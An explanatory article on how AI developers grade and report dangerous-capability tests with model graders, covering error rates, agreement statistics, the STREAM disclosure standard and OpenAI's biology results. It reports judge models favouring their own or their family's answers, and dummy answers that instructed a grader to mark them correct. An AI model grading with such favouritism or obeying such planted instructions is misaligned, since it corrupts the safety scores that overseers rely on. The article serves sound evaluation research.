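# How AI developers report hazard test results that were graded by AI models, and what outside reviewers say about it

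## How a model grader turns an answer into a hazard score

AI developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it and what they found. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. Much of the card covers everyday conduct, but one part covers catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems. Developers test for these abilities before release, and in some of the tests another AI model, called a model grader, scores the model's free-form answers. The literature also calls a model grader an "autograder" or an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

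Developers use these tests to apply policies they wrote for themselves. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a few kinds of severe risk and sorts its models by two levels, High and Critical. In biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by finding and exploiting, on its own, unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 draws a similar line between known and novel weapons.

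A developer can still release a model that reaches a level, but must put safeguards in place. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews those safeguards before the leadership decides on a release, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

No benchmark can measure weapon-making itself, so developers test proxies. OpenAI reasons that a novice's main bottleneck is likely to be hands-on laboratory skill, so it asks models to troubleshoot failed lab procedures. It gives each such test an indicative threshold, a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have the dangerous capability. The threshold is often based on how people score. For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a set of 108 short-answer questions about faulty procedures, OpenAI tested 19 scientists with PhDs and set the threshold at their 80th percentile, which was 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%. It passed the thresholds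 of the other three tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

A threshold doesn't determine on its own whether a developer releases a model, but scores can fall very close to it. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of them.

Refusals make a model look less able than it is, and a refusal-adjusted score corrects for this. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves the refused questions out. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% before OpenAI's adjustment and 90.00% after it. Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or partial replies, and SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Developers can also avoid the problem by testing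 a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse.

### Four ways to score an answer

Marking a multiple-choice test requires no judgment, because software compares each response with an answer key, which lists the correct choices. SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test offers four to ten statements per question, and OpenAI gives credit only when the model picks every true statement and no false one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that fixed options can contain patterns that help a model pick the right one, and that multiple-choice results may poorly predict how a model performs on open-ended questions.

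Software can also check work that has a measurable outcome. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known browser-engine flaws into working attacks. A program verifies up to 16 milestones for each flaw, and a model that runs arbitrary code earns full credit. OpenAI asks the model in one of its biology tests to predict how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell will package, then compares the predictions with laboratory measurements.

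This kind of scoring depends on the quality of the reference it uses. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test because it treated another model's predictions as the correct answers, so a rising score might only mean that the new model had learned to copy the old one's mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring in its DNA screening test may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it had dropped a set of computational biology tasks, partly because of concerns about how the scorers worked.

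Human experts can judge almost anything, including whether a long plan would succeed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had specialists rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight equal to a world-leading expert's). Anthropic also scored written virology protocols on a 96-point rubric, a list of criteria by which an answer earns points. But experts don't always agree. When three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0.

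Model graders replace expert graders when answers are free text and too numerous for people to read. Some read only the answer, while others, better called agent judges, can run tools, inspect files or review the full record of a task before grading.

### From answer to score

Model grading of a written answer goes roughly as follows.

1. The developer puts a question to the model under test, and the model writes an answer.
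2. Software combines the question, the answer and the reference material (a rubric, a model answer or both) into a grading prompt, which also holds instructions for marking.
3. The grader reads the prompt and writes a verdict: right or wrong, or a number of points, often with a short justification.
4. Software extracts the verdict. The developer may have the grader mark the same answer several times and combine the marks.
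5. The developer averages over all questions, and usually over several attempts by the tested model, and sets the result against the threshold.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample grading prompt to show what a developer could publish. Following the prompt, the grader takes each step of a proposed lab protocol, finds the most similar step in a "gold standard" answer, and awards one point if the content and level of detail match, even if the wording differs. The grader then prints a table with a one-sentence reason for each mark. In the example, the grader does this five times and the median is the final score, which limits the effect of a single outlier.

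People made many judgments when they wrote that prompt, before the grader received any answers. Capable models score low if the rubric is too rigid, for example if it accepts only one unit of measurement, while a well-phrased guess can get credit if the rubric is too loose. Marking each answer five times fixes neither problem, because all five marks use the same rubric.

Grading the same answer several times can also show where the grader is unsure. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had an open model mark each school science answer ten times, using a prompt that contained the question, the reference answer and the rubric. They kept a mark only when enough of the ten runs agreed and left the rest to humans. With right-or-wrong marks, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.1% as the share of answers left to the model fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

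Developers accept these complications because expert marking is slow and expensive. In another sample text, McCaslin and colleagues imagine three experts who each spend eight minutes on an answer. At that pace, marking ProtocolQA's 108 questions once would take 43 hours of expert time, and developers often test several snapshots of a model during training. OpenAI also says it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wants automated tests that can keep up, alongside expert "deep dives."

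### Checking the grader

Grader validation means comparing a grader's scores with those of human experts, or of another grader, on the same answers. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what a system card should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark, including the result of grader validation. This result is usually an agreement statistic, a number that measures how closely two graders agree. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the standard accepts an attestation, a public statement by an independent party that it has seen and checked the material.

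Raw agreement is the simplest such number, and it flatters. Suppose that nine answers in ten are wrong. A grader that rejects everything then agrees with the experts 90% of the time and has no skill at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each passed answers at random, at its own overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that rejects everything gets 0.

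For marks on a scale, researchers often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's. They order the answers from best to worst by each grader's marks and compute how well the two orders match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Because only the order counts, a grader that marks every answer ten points lower than the experts do still has a perfect rank correlation with them. A high rank correlation therefore supports using the grader to decide which answer is better, but not to decide whether an average exceeds 54%.

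Kappa has a blind spot at a threshold as well, and it takes some arithmetic to see it.

### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented, apart from the 54% threshold, which is the one OpenAI uses for ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Suppose that a model truly answers 60% of the questions correctly, in the sense that a panel of experts would accept 60% of its answers. The grader is a little strict. It accepts 85% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

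0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.53

or 53%, just under the threshold, for a model that belongs six points above it.

The validation figures look reassuring. The grader and the experts both judge 51% of answers correct and 38% wrong, so they agree on 89%. Chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.53 + 0.40 × 0.47, or about 0.51, so kappa is about 0.78.

A lenient grader can put a weaker model above a threshold that its true score falls below. If the model gets 50% of answers right, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, the reported score is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.15, or 55%.

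| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 60% | 50% |
| Correct answers accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% | 15% |
| Reported score | 53% | 55% |
| Agreement with experts | 89% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The two graders appear equally good, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. A lenient grader's mistakes may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, whereas a strict grader's mistakes can make a dangerous model look safe.

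Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader overstates the score when the true share of correct answers is low and understates it when that share is high. The error changes direction when the true share equals the rate of accepting wrong answers divided by the sum of that rate and the rate of rejecting correct ones. This point is 25% for the strict grader above and 75% for the lenient one. OpenAI's thresholds for its two open-ended troubleshooting tests in biology, 36.4% and 54%, both lie in between, so if a model's true score were at either threshold, the strict grader would understate it and the lenient one would overstate it.

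The grader's error stays the same size however long the test is. A longer test does reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. On a test of 108 questions, that uncertainty is about five points (one standard error).

In principle, a developer who knows the grader's two error rates can correct the reported score. Lee and colleagues use a correction from 1978, which adds the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects to the reported score, subtracts 1, and divides the result by the sum of the grader's two success rates minus 1. For the strict grader, that is (0.53 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which recovers the true score of 0.60. In practice, the developer has to estimate the rates from a fair number of answers that humans have also marked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate grader than either of these, about 200 human-marked answers narrow the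 uncertainty in the corrected score to a band ten points wide.

A single agreement figure can't replace those rates. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends judging a model grader by the average of its two success rates. This is a sensible guard against a grader that rejects everything, but it can't distinguish the two graders in the table, which both average 90%. The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to report each rate separately and to state whether they measured the rates on the model being tested or carried them over from another, since rates measured on an older model's answers may not hold for a newer one's.

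### Where graders go wrong

Favouritism is the grading error that bears most directly on system cards, because a developer may well use one of its own models to grade the next. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every model it tested as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about eight percent of the bias. The judges seem to favour text in their own style, whether or not the source is shown.

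Model graders also prefer answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models compare answers in pairs, with no model judging its own output. Each family's judges gave that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from the other families did. Judges could also predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for that reduced the measured effect by 61%.

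A model grader can favour its own answers even when the rubric is precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97% of those verdicts right, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing item when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. On a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Majority votes among judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

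After allowing for real differences in quality, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for models from a judge's own family among the judges of three answer-writing models. The size of this bias seems to depend on the models and the task, which is a reason to measure it for the grader in use rather than borrow a figure from elsewhere.

Some grading errors are unrelated to kinship. The grader that Deng and colleagues studied was more lenient than the human markers and often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers. It also did worse with finer marking schemes, with kappa falling from 0.51 for right-or-wrong marks to 0.34 for five categories. Swapping words for synonyms affected its marking more than typing errors did, although some of the swaps had changed the meaning. It resisted manipulation better, rejecting more than 90% of the researchers' dummy answers, some of which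 were just instructions to mark the answer correct.

When a model grader compares two answers side by side, their order affects its verdict. In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Hazard tests that grade one answer at a time against a rubric avoid this problem.

Graders trained on similar text may also make the same error about a lab technique, in which case their grades will match each other but not a virologist's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* says in its subtitle that consensus between models is not human alignment. A developer that validates its grader only against a second model could therefore report high agreement even when the score is wrong.

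## What the STREAM standard asks a system card to say about its grader

Readers of a system card can't account for a grader's mistakes unless the developer tells them which model did the grading, what instructions it had and who checked it. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria, three of which deal with model graders.

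Seven of the eight authors came from GovAI (a research organisation for AI governance), METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), SecureBio and Stanford University, and the eighth, McCaslin, was independent. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written in 2024 for analysing developers' weapons-related test reports. The three lead authors each extended it separately, based on gaps they had noticed in recent cards, and then merged their drafts. They sought comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, chosen for their knowledge of transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or the misuse of chemical and biological agents.

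The companies' involvement shaped STREAM. One of its stated aims is to avoid giving safety teams much more work than a rigorous test already involves, so it mostly requires developers to describe what they did and rarely requires anything new. This explains its most surprising rule about graders, which applies to developers who never checked theirs.

### How the scoring works

The criteria fall into six groups: the threat that a test addresses, how people built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list for full credit. A card gets one point ("satisfied") if it includes everything in the minimum and all or most of the longer list, half a point ("partially satisfied") for the minimum alone, and no points ("not satisfied") for anything less. Reviewers score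 each test separately, except on the five interpretation criteria, which they can apply once to the whole chemical and biological section.

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test. Multiple-choice tests need no grader, and some criteria apply only to tests with a human baseline, others only to tests without one. If a model grades the test and the card includes a human baseline, 23 criteria apply. A card that omitted the grader entirely could still score 20 out of 23. McCaslin and colleagues think a card that falls short of "satisfied" on any criterion gives outsiders too little to scrutinise the tests independently, whatever its total. They included the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

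They also wanted different reviewers to reach similar scores, and had five people apply a late draft to two recent cards before they settled the wording. They give no agreement figure for that trial, although STREAM asks developers for such figures. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the finished version to three real cards in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found that doing so "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". They settled most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, so reviewers who are new to it might disagree more.

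### Naming the grader and showing its instructions

Under criterion 2(v-a), the developer must at least name the base model that did the grading. For full credit, it must also say whether it modified that model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) or giving it extra tools, and describe any changes that could affect the results. STREAM gives a sample text for each criterion. In this one, an imaginary developer has fine-tuned its grader on 2,847 expert-marked microbiology answers to questions that were not in the test. The grader also has a detailed rubric, is told to reason step by step, and can use a database of standard laboratory protocols.

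The grader's name alone is useful because it shows whether the grader belongs to the same family as the model under test. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that graders score models from their own family more favourably, a bias that Awuni and colleagues also measured. The criterion doesn't require the grader's version number, but a reporting template at the back of the standard has a blank for it. Developers should fill it in, since two versions with the same name may grade differently.

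Criterion 2(v-b) covers the grading materials and process. To meet the minimum, the developer must briefly describe the rubric and instructions, or provide a shortened or redacted copy, and explain how the grader judged an answer, such as by its similarity to a reference answer. Full credit requires an example of the actual grading prompt, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. The developer must also state whether the grader marked each answer more than once and, if so, how the marks were combined. The sample for this criterion is the protocol-grading prompt described earlier.

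An actual prompt is much more informative than a description. The sample prompt shows that the grader compares every protocol with a single reference answer, which could penalise a sound protocol that takes another route. A one-line summary such as "a model scored answers against an expert rubric" would probably meet STREAM's minimum requirement, but it would leave out that detail.

### Reporting whether anyone checked the grader

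The criterion on validation, 2(v-c), has the most conditions. At minimum, the developer must state whether it compared the grader with human experts, another model grader, or nothing. If it used human experts, it must give their number and qualifications. Full credit also requires an agreement statistic, such as Cohen's kappa or a Spearman correlation, and a statement of whether the comparison covered every answer or a subset. A developer that did no validation can still earn full credit by briefly explaining why.

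In the sample text, three experts with PhDs in microbiology independently regrade 192 of the model's 1,920 answers, chosen at random. Their marks have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's, and they report "no egregious errors" in its output.

Regrading 192 answers three times would be a substantial check. It would take about 77 hours at eight minutes an answer, the pace in STREAM's sample on human grading, compared with 768 hours for all 1,920 answers. Lee and colleagues used a similar number of human-marked answers, about 200, in their example of correcting a reported score.

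But readers can't make such a correction from a rank correlation, because it doesn't show how strict the grader is. They would need the grader's two error rates or, for marks on a scale, the average gap between its marks and the experts'. STREAM lets developers choose the statistic and doesn't require error rates. A developer could copy the sample almost word for word, earn the full point, and leave readers unable to tell which side of a threshold the true score falls on.

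Here is how the scoring rules, read strictly, would treat some imaginary cards.

| What the card discloses about validation | Points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The developer did not validate the grader | 0.5 |
| The developer did not validate the grader because expert time was too expensive | 1 |
| Kappa of 0.8 with human experts on a tenth of the answers, but not who or how many they were | 0 |
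| Three virologists with PhDs regraded a tenth of the answers, with "good agreement" but no figure | 0.5 |
| The same three virologists, with a kappa of 0.8 | 1 |
| The same three virologists, with a kappa of 0.2 | 1 |
| A second model regraded a tenth of the answers, with a kappa of 0.8 | 1 |

A developer that paid three virologists to check its grader but reported their findings vaguely therefore scores lower than one that skipped the check and explained why. This is defensible for a transparency standard, because a reader who learns that nobody checked the grader knows to be wary, while a reader told only that there was "good agreement" can't tell how close it was. A developer that publishes a kappa of 0.2 also deserves credit, because it has given readers the information they need to distrust its score.

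STREAM's rule on explaining why a grader wasn't validated is harder to defend. It asks only that the explanation be brief, so lack of time would presumably be enough, even when the test was central to the developer's safety case. STREAM is stricter about human baselines. A developer that leaves one out must explain why it was infeasible or uninformative, supply supporting details for full credit, and offer readers another point of comparison. STREAM could have applied the same rule to graders, with a second model or a few dozen hand-marked answers as the fallback. Its template also has blanks for describing a validation but none for explaining why there wasn't one, so a developer that skipped validation and filled in the template faithfully would get only half a point.

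STREAM gives the same credit for validating a grader against a second model as for validating it against experts, although two models can easily make the same mistake. It does this even though it says that expert grading is often the most credible kind for complicated tasks, and that comparison with another grader can increase confidence "in some cases".

The criterion also does not require the developer to state which model's answers the experts regraded. A developer could validate its grader once, on the answers of a model from two years earlier, and cite the same figure in every later card, even if the grader's error rates had since changed.

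### The rubric and the human graders

A separate criterion, 2(iii), covers how people wrote and checked the rubric or answer key, because experts and a model grader can agree with each other and still be wrong if they share a bad rubric. For an unmodified public benchmark, the developer must at least name the benchmark and the institution behind it. Otherwise, it must describe the qualifications and affiliations of the people who wrote the grading materials. For full credit, the developer must also state whether and how anyone checked those materials and, where relevant, what happened to questions with ambiguous answers.

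In the sample text, two microbiologists write the rubric and a research team refines it while reviewing the grader's output. Two more microbiologists then check the questions and rubrics independently, and the developer discards five questions on which they disagreed. Refining a rubric this way is sensible because real answers expose gaps that its writers missed, but if those answers come from the model under test, the rubric may end up fitting the way that model tends to answer. The final independent check offers some protection against this.

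The standard is inconsistent about private tests built by an outside organisation. The main text requires developers to report the writers' qualifications for these tests. The checklist at the back, which reviewers use for scoring, requires this only if the developer built the test itself or changed it in a way that affects grading. Under the checklist, a developer that bought a private test could therefore earn half a point by naming the supplier. Both the main text and the checklist require the writers' qualifications for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, because OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one and so had to change how it graded the answers.

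STREAM has three parallel criteria for human graders. The first covers who the graders were. The developer must give their qualifications and affiliations, and for full credit must also say how many there were, how it recruited them and what training they received, if any. The second covers the grading process. The developer must describe the instructions and say whether the graders knew whose answers they were marking. For full credit, it must also say how many people marked each answer and how they resolved disagreements. The third covers agreement between graders. The developer must at least say whether agreement was high, and for full credit must report a statistic, or briefly describe the disagreements if no statistic suits the test.

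In STREAM's samples for human grading, five microbiologists train for two hours. Three of them mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and their scores differ on 23% of the questions. They discuss each of those for 15 minutes, and the developer drops the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. Their agreement is 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works for any number of graders. Most of the disputes concern answers that are technically correct but use unusual terms or methods, and a model grader with a rigid rubric might well misgrade the same answers.

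STREAM's reporting requirements are looser for model graders than for human graders in two respects. A developer that uses several human graders must report how well they agreed with one another, but one that runs a model grader five times need only report how it combined the five marks. Reporting the spread of those marks would take no extra work and would show readers how consistent the grader was. The criteria for model graders also omit blinding. Blinding a model wouldn't achieve much, since it removed little bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, but a developer could easily state whether the grading prompt named the model under test.

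A developer can also meet the criterion on statistical uncertainty without accounting for the grader's error. For full credit, it must publish a confidence interval or a similar measure and the number of times it ran the test. In the sample, ten runs give a mean of 47.3% and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. An interval of this kind covers only chance variation between runs, so it leaves out the error from a grader that is too strict in all ten.

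### Attestation for details too sensitive to publish

Some grading materials are themselves hazardous, since a rubric for a dangerous procedure may describe how to carry it out. McCaslin and colleagues prefer redaction where it is enough. In their sample test question, they redact the pathogen and every laboratory step but leave in the kind of task, the number of steps and the approximate length of the answer, so a reader can still judge how hard the question is.

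Where redaction isn't enough, a developer can use an attestation. The developer withholds the detail from the public but shares it with an independent party, such as a government AI safety or security institute. If the developer confirms in the card that it shared that specific information, and includes the party's statement, it loses no points for the omission. Developers can do this for any detail they reasonably believe they shouldn't publish, including details the standard doesn't flag as sensitive. When Reed and colleagues scored real cards, they counted a missing detail as present if the developer gave sensitivity as its reason and supplied an attestation.

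Little of what STREAM requires about graders should need this treatment. The name of the grading model, the number of experts and their kappa wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but the full rubric and the prompt might. STREAM is also meant not to force developers to reveal proprietary methods, and a developer might argue that its modifications to the grader are proprietary.

The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. An institute might write that it has received the rubric, or that its own virologists marked fifty answers with the rubric and reached the same scores as the grader. The second statement would be far stronger evidence, but STREAM doesn't distinguish between them. It has no rule on how thorough the party's review must be or whether the developer may pay for it.

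The idea of showing different details to different audiences predates STREAM. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorted the details of biological tests into three levels in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Developers can publish high-level findings and results on public benchmarks, share in-depth methods within trusted networks, and disclose private datasets only in private. An unredacted grading prompt would probably belong in the middle level. Canada's AI Safety Institute gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED. It wants evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols openly. According to a summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it also wants them to withhold sensitive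 weapons-related and cyber datasets.

### Scope and later versions

STREAM rates how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A badly flawed test can get full marks if the developer describes it in enough detail for outsiders to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe.

Reviewers count only what is in the card. If the designers of a benchmark validated its grader and published the result in their own paper, a developer gets no credit for that unless its card repeats the details. STREAM requires this so that readers can find all the evidence in one place. The rule can make a card look worse than the testing behind it, but the developer can fix that by copying in a few sentences.

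The criteria cover chemical and biological benchmarks. They don't fully cover red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. STREAM offers some preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies, and predicts that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward". That may be optimistic for graders. If an agent judge can open files and run tools, readers need to know more than its prompt, and the three criteria don't specifically require a list of the files and records it could see.

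No such extension or second version seems to have appeared, although STREAM describes version 1 as a starting point to be updated. Version 1 was still the latest in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues used it. GovAI's page for the standard describes it as "initially focusing on" chemistry and biology and lists no successor.

In July 2026 a network of public AI institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document, which deals with automated evaluations. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) notes that a language model often does the scoring in such evaluations. According to UK AISI, the network's document includes scoring criteria among the things evaluators must handle consistently to get comparable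 results. The network wrote it for third-party evaluators rather than as a checklist for the developers who write system cards.

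## OpenAI's biology and chemistry results, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI disclosed more about its biology graders in August 2025 than a year later. In 2025 it named the models that marked two of its free-response tests and mentioned a check against a human expert. In three cards from June to September 2026, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, it reported free-response scores without saying who or what marked the answers. By September 2026 it had rebuilt its tests for the Critical level, and software now marks them by comparing a model's predictions with laboratory measurements.

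None of these tests cover chemistry. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses its biology results to indicate the risk from both.

### From a study of people to an open-weight release

In 2024 OpenAI asked people long-form questions about creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience working with dangerous pathogens in national security, helped write the questions and detailed rubrics. OpenAI plotted the pass rates but didn't say who or what had marked the answers. It separately tested GPT-4o on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, where the model scored 69% when OpenAI took the most common of its ten answers to each question as its final answer.

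A year later, models both wrote and graded the long-form answers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the grader was o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, and OpenAI checked it against one biosecurity expert. That check could reveal a badly wrong grader, but not whether a second expert would have agreed with the first. Experts do disagree, as the three chemists who rated Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did.

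The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them, and OpenAI can't take them back. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by training the larger model first to stop refusing and then to be as capable in biology as they could make it. According to the appendix of their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, GPT-4o graded open-ended ProtocolQA using a grading prompt, and an "LLM autograder" graded the long-form questions.

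The release version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline. The retrained version still fell short of the experts on protocol troubleshooting, even though the researchers had trained it to find errors that they had used another OpenAI model, o3, to plant in protocols from the internet. Across OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

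A strict grader could have scored a model that belonged at High below that threshold, whereas favouritism would have raised its score. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could do, and a GPT-4o grader that preferred OpenAI's style would have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them. On ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues found the retrained model only slightly ahead of DeepSeek's, so even a small bias could account for the difference.

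ChatGPT agent, which can browse and act on a user's behalf, was the first OpenAI product classed as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported that July. OpenAI called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three GPT-5.6 models as High. Now that OpenAI routinely treats its flagship models as High, a grading error on one High-level test is less likely to change a release, and it is harder to decide whether a model has reached Critical than whether it has reached High.

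### What OpenAI discloses about the marking

Two free-response tests remain in the 2026 cards: ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench, which Wallace and colleagues introduced. The cards no longer include the long-form questions, the only test whose grader experts had checked. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for approved life-science organisations, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update to the models in ChatGPT. In both, OpenAI describes the two tests in almost the same words as in the Astra card.

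| Document | Free-response test | What OpenAI discloses about the marking |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o System Card*, 2024 | Long-form threat questions, answered by people | Detailed rubrics written with Gryphon Scientific; no grader named |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss card, August 2025 | Long-form biorisk questions | Grader: o1-preview, checked against one biosecurity expert |
| Wallace and colleagues, August 2025 | Long-form biorisk questions | Grader: an "LLM autograder" |
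| Wallace and colleagues, August 2025 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Grader: GPT-4o with a grading prompt |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, June 2026 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench | No grader, prompt, rubric or validation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench | No grader, prompt, rubric or validation |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench | No grader, prompt, rubric or validation |

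The introduction and overview table in the Astra card's biology section also omit the scoring method for the open-ended tests, though the table separates these from the multiple-choice tests.

Readers of the three latest cards can't be sure that a model graded the answers. One probably did, since OpenAI used GPT-4o for grading in 2025 and wants automated tests that can keep pace with its releases. But GPT-4o was more than two years old when the Astra card came out. If OpenAI has replaced it, a ProtocolQA score from 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2025. OpenAI gives the same warning about its everyday safety tests, saying that graders change over time and that old scores generally aren't directly comparable with new ones.

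OpenAI could name a grader without revealing hazardous information, and it does describe its graders elsewhere. In the August card, OpenAI explains that its hallucination tests use a language model with web access to look for factual errors. In the Rosalind card, it describes LifeSciBench, a benchmark of useful research tasks, as "externally expert-judged". With a similar sentence under ProtocolQA, readers would have known whether to worry about grading errors by a model or by a person.

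### GPT-6 Astra on the two troubleshooting tests

OpenAI discloses much more about where the questions came from. The ProtocolQA questions come from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each is based on a common published protocol with an "egregious" error added. The question describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI considers its open-ended version harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice original.

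For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions per protocol, each with a subtle or realistic mistake and the failure it caused. After an independent expert review, 52 protocols and 156 questions remained. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, became the threshold. With 12 scores, that percentile falls around the third or fourth best, so one or two people largely determine the threshold.

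Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, well above the threshold for that test, and 41.36% on ProtocolQA, well below its threshold of 54%. The ProtocolQA score doesn't equal a whole number of correct answers out of 108 questions, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. Three attempts per question would fit, with 134 correct answers out of 324.

For Astra's true score to be above the ProtocolQA threshold, the grader would have to be poor. If it accepted 5% of wrong answers, it would have to reject about 28% of correct ones to turn a true score of 54% into the reported 41%. An agreement figure might not reveal the problem, because the grader would still match the experts on 83% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.66.

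OpenAI doesn't say who graded the 19 scientists whose scores set the threshold, which affects how far grading errors could distort the comparison with Astra. If the same grader marked the scientists and Astra equally strictly, its errors couldn't have reversed their order. The strict grader in the invented example, which accepts 85% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, would turn true scores of 61% and 45% into roughly the 54% and 41% that OpenAI reports. If people graded the scientists and a model graded Astra, the errors wouldn't cancel. Even with a shared grader, they might not cancel fully, because scientists and language models write differently and a grader may be harsher on one style.

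ProtocolQA is also the one High-level test on which OpenAI's newer models seem to have stopped improving. OpenAI reported 44.14% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, slightly more than Astra scored in September, though a gap that small means little on 108 questions. Astra scored 55.78% on SecureBio's virology questions, where human experts averaged 22.1%. The ProtocolQA questions that the models still get wrong may need laboratory experience that no text conveys, or the answer key may list only one fix per protocol, so that the grader rejects others that would work. An expert could largely settle this by reading a few dozen of the rejected answers.

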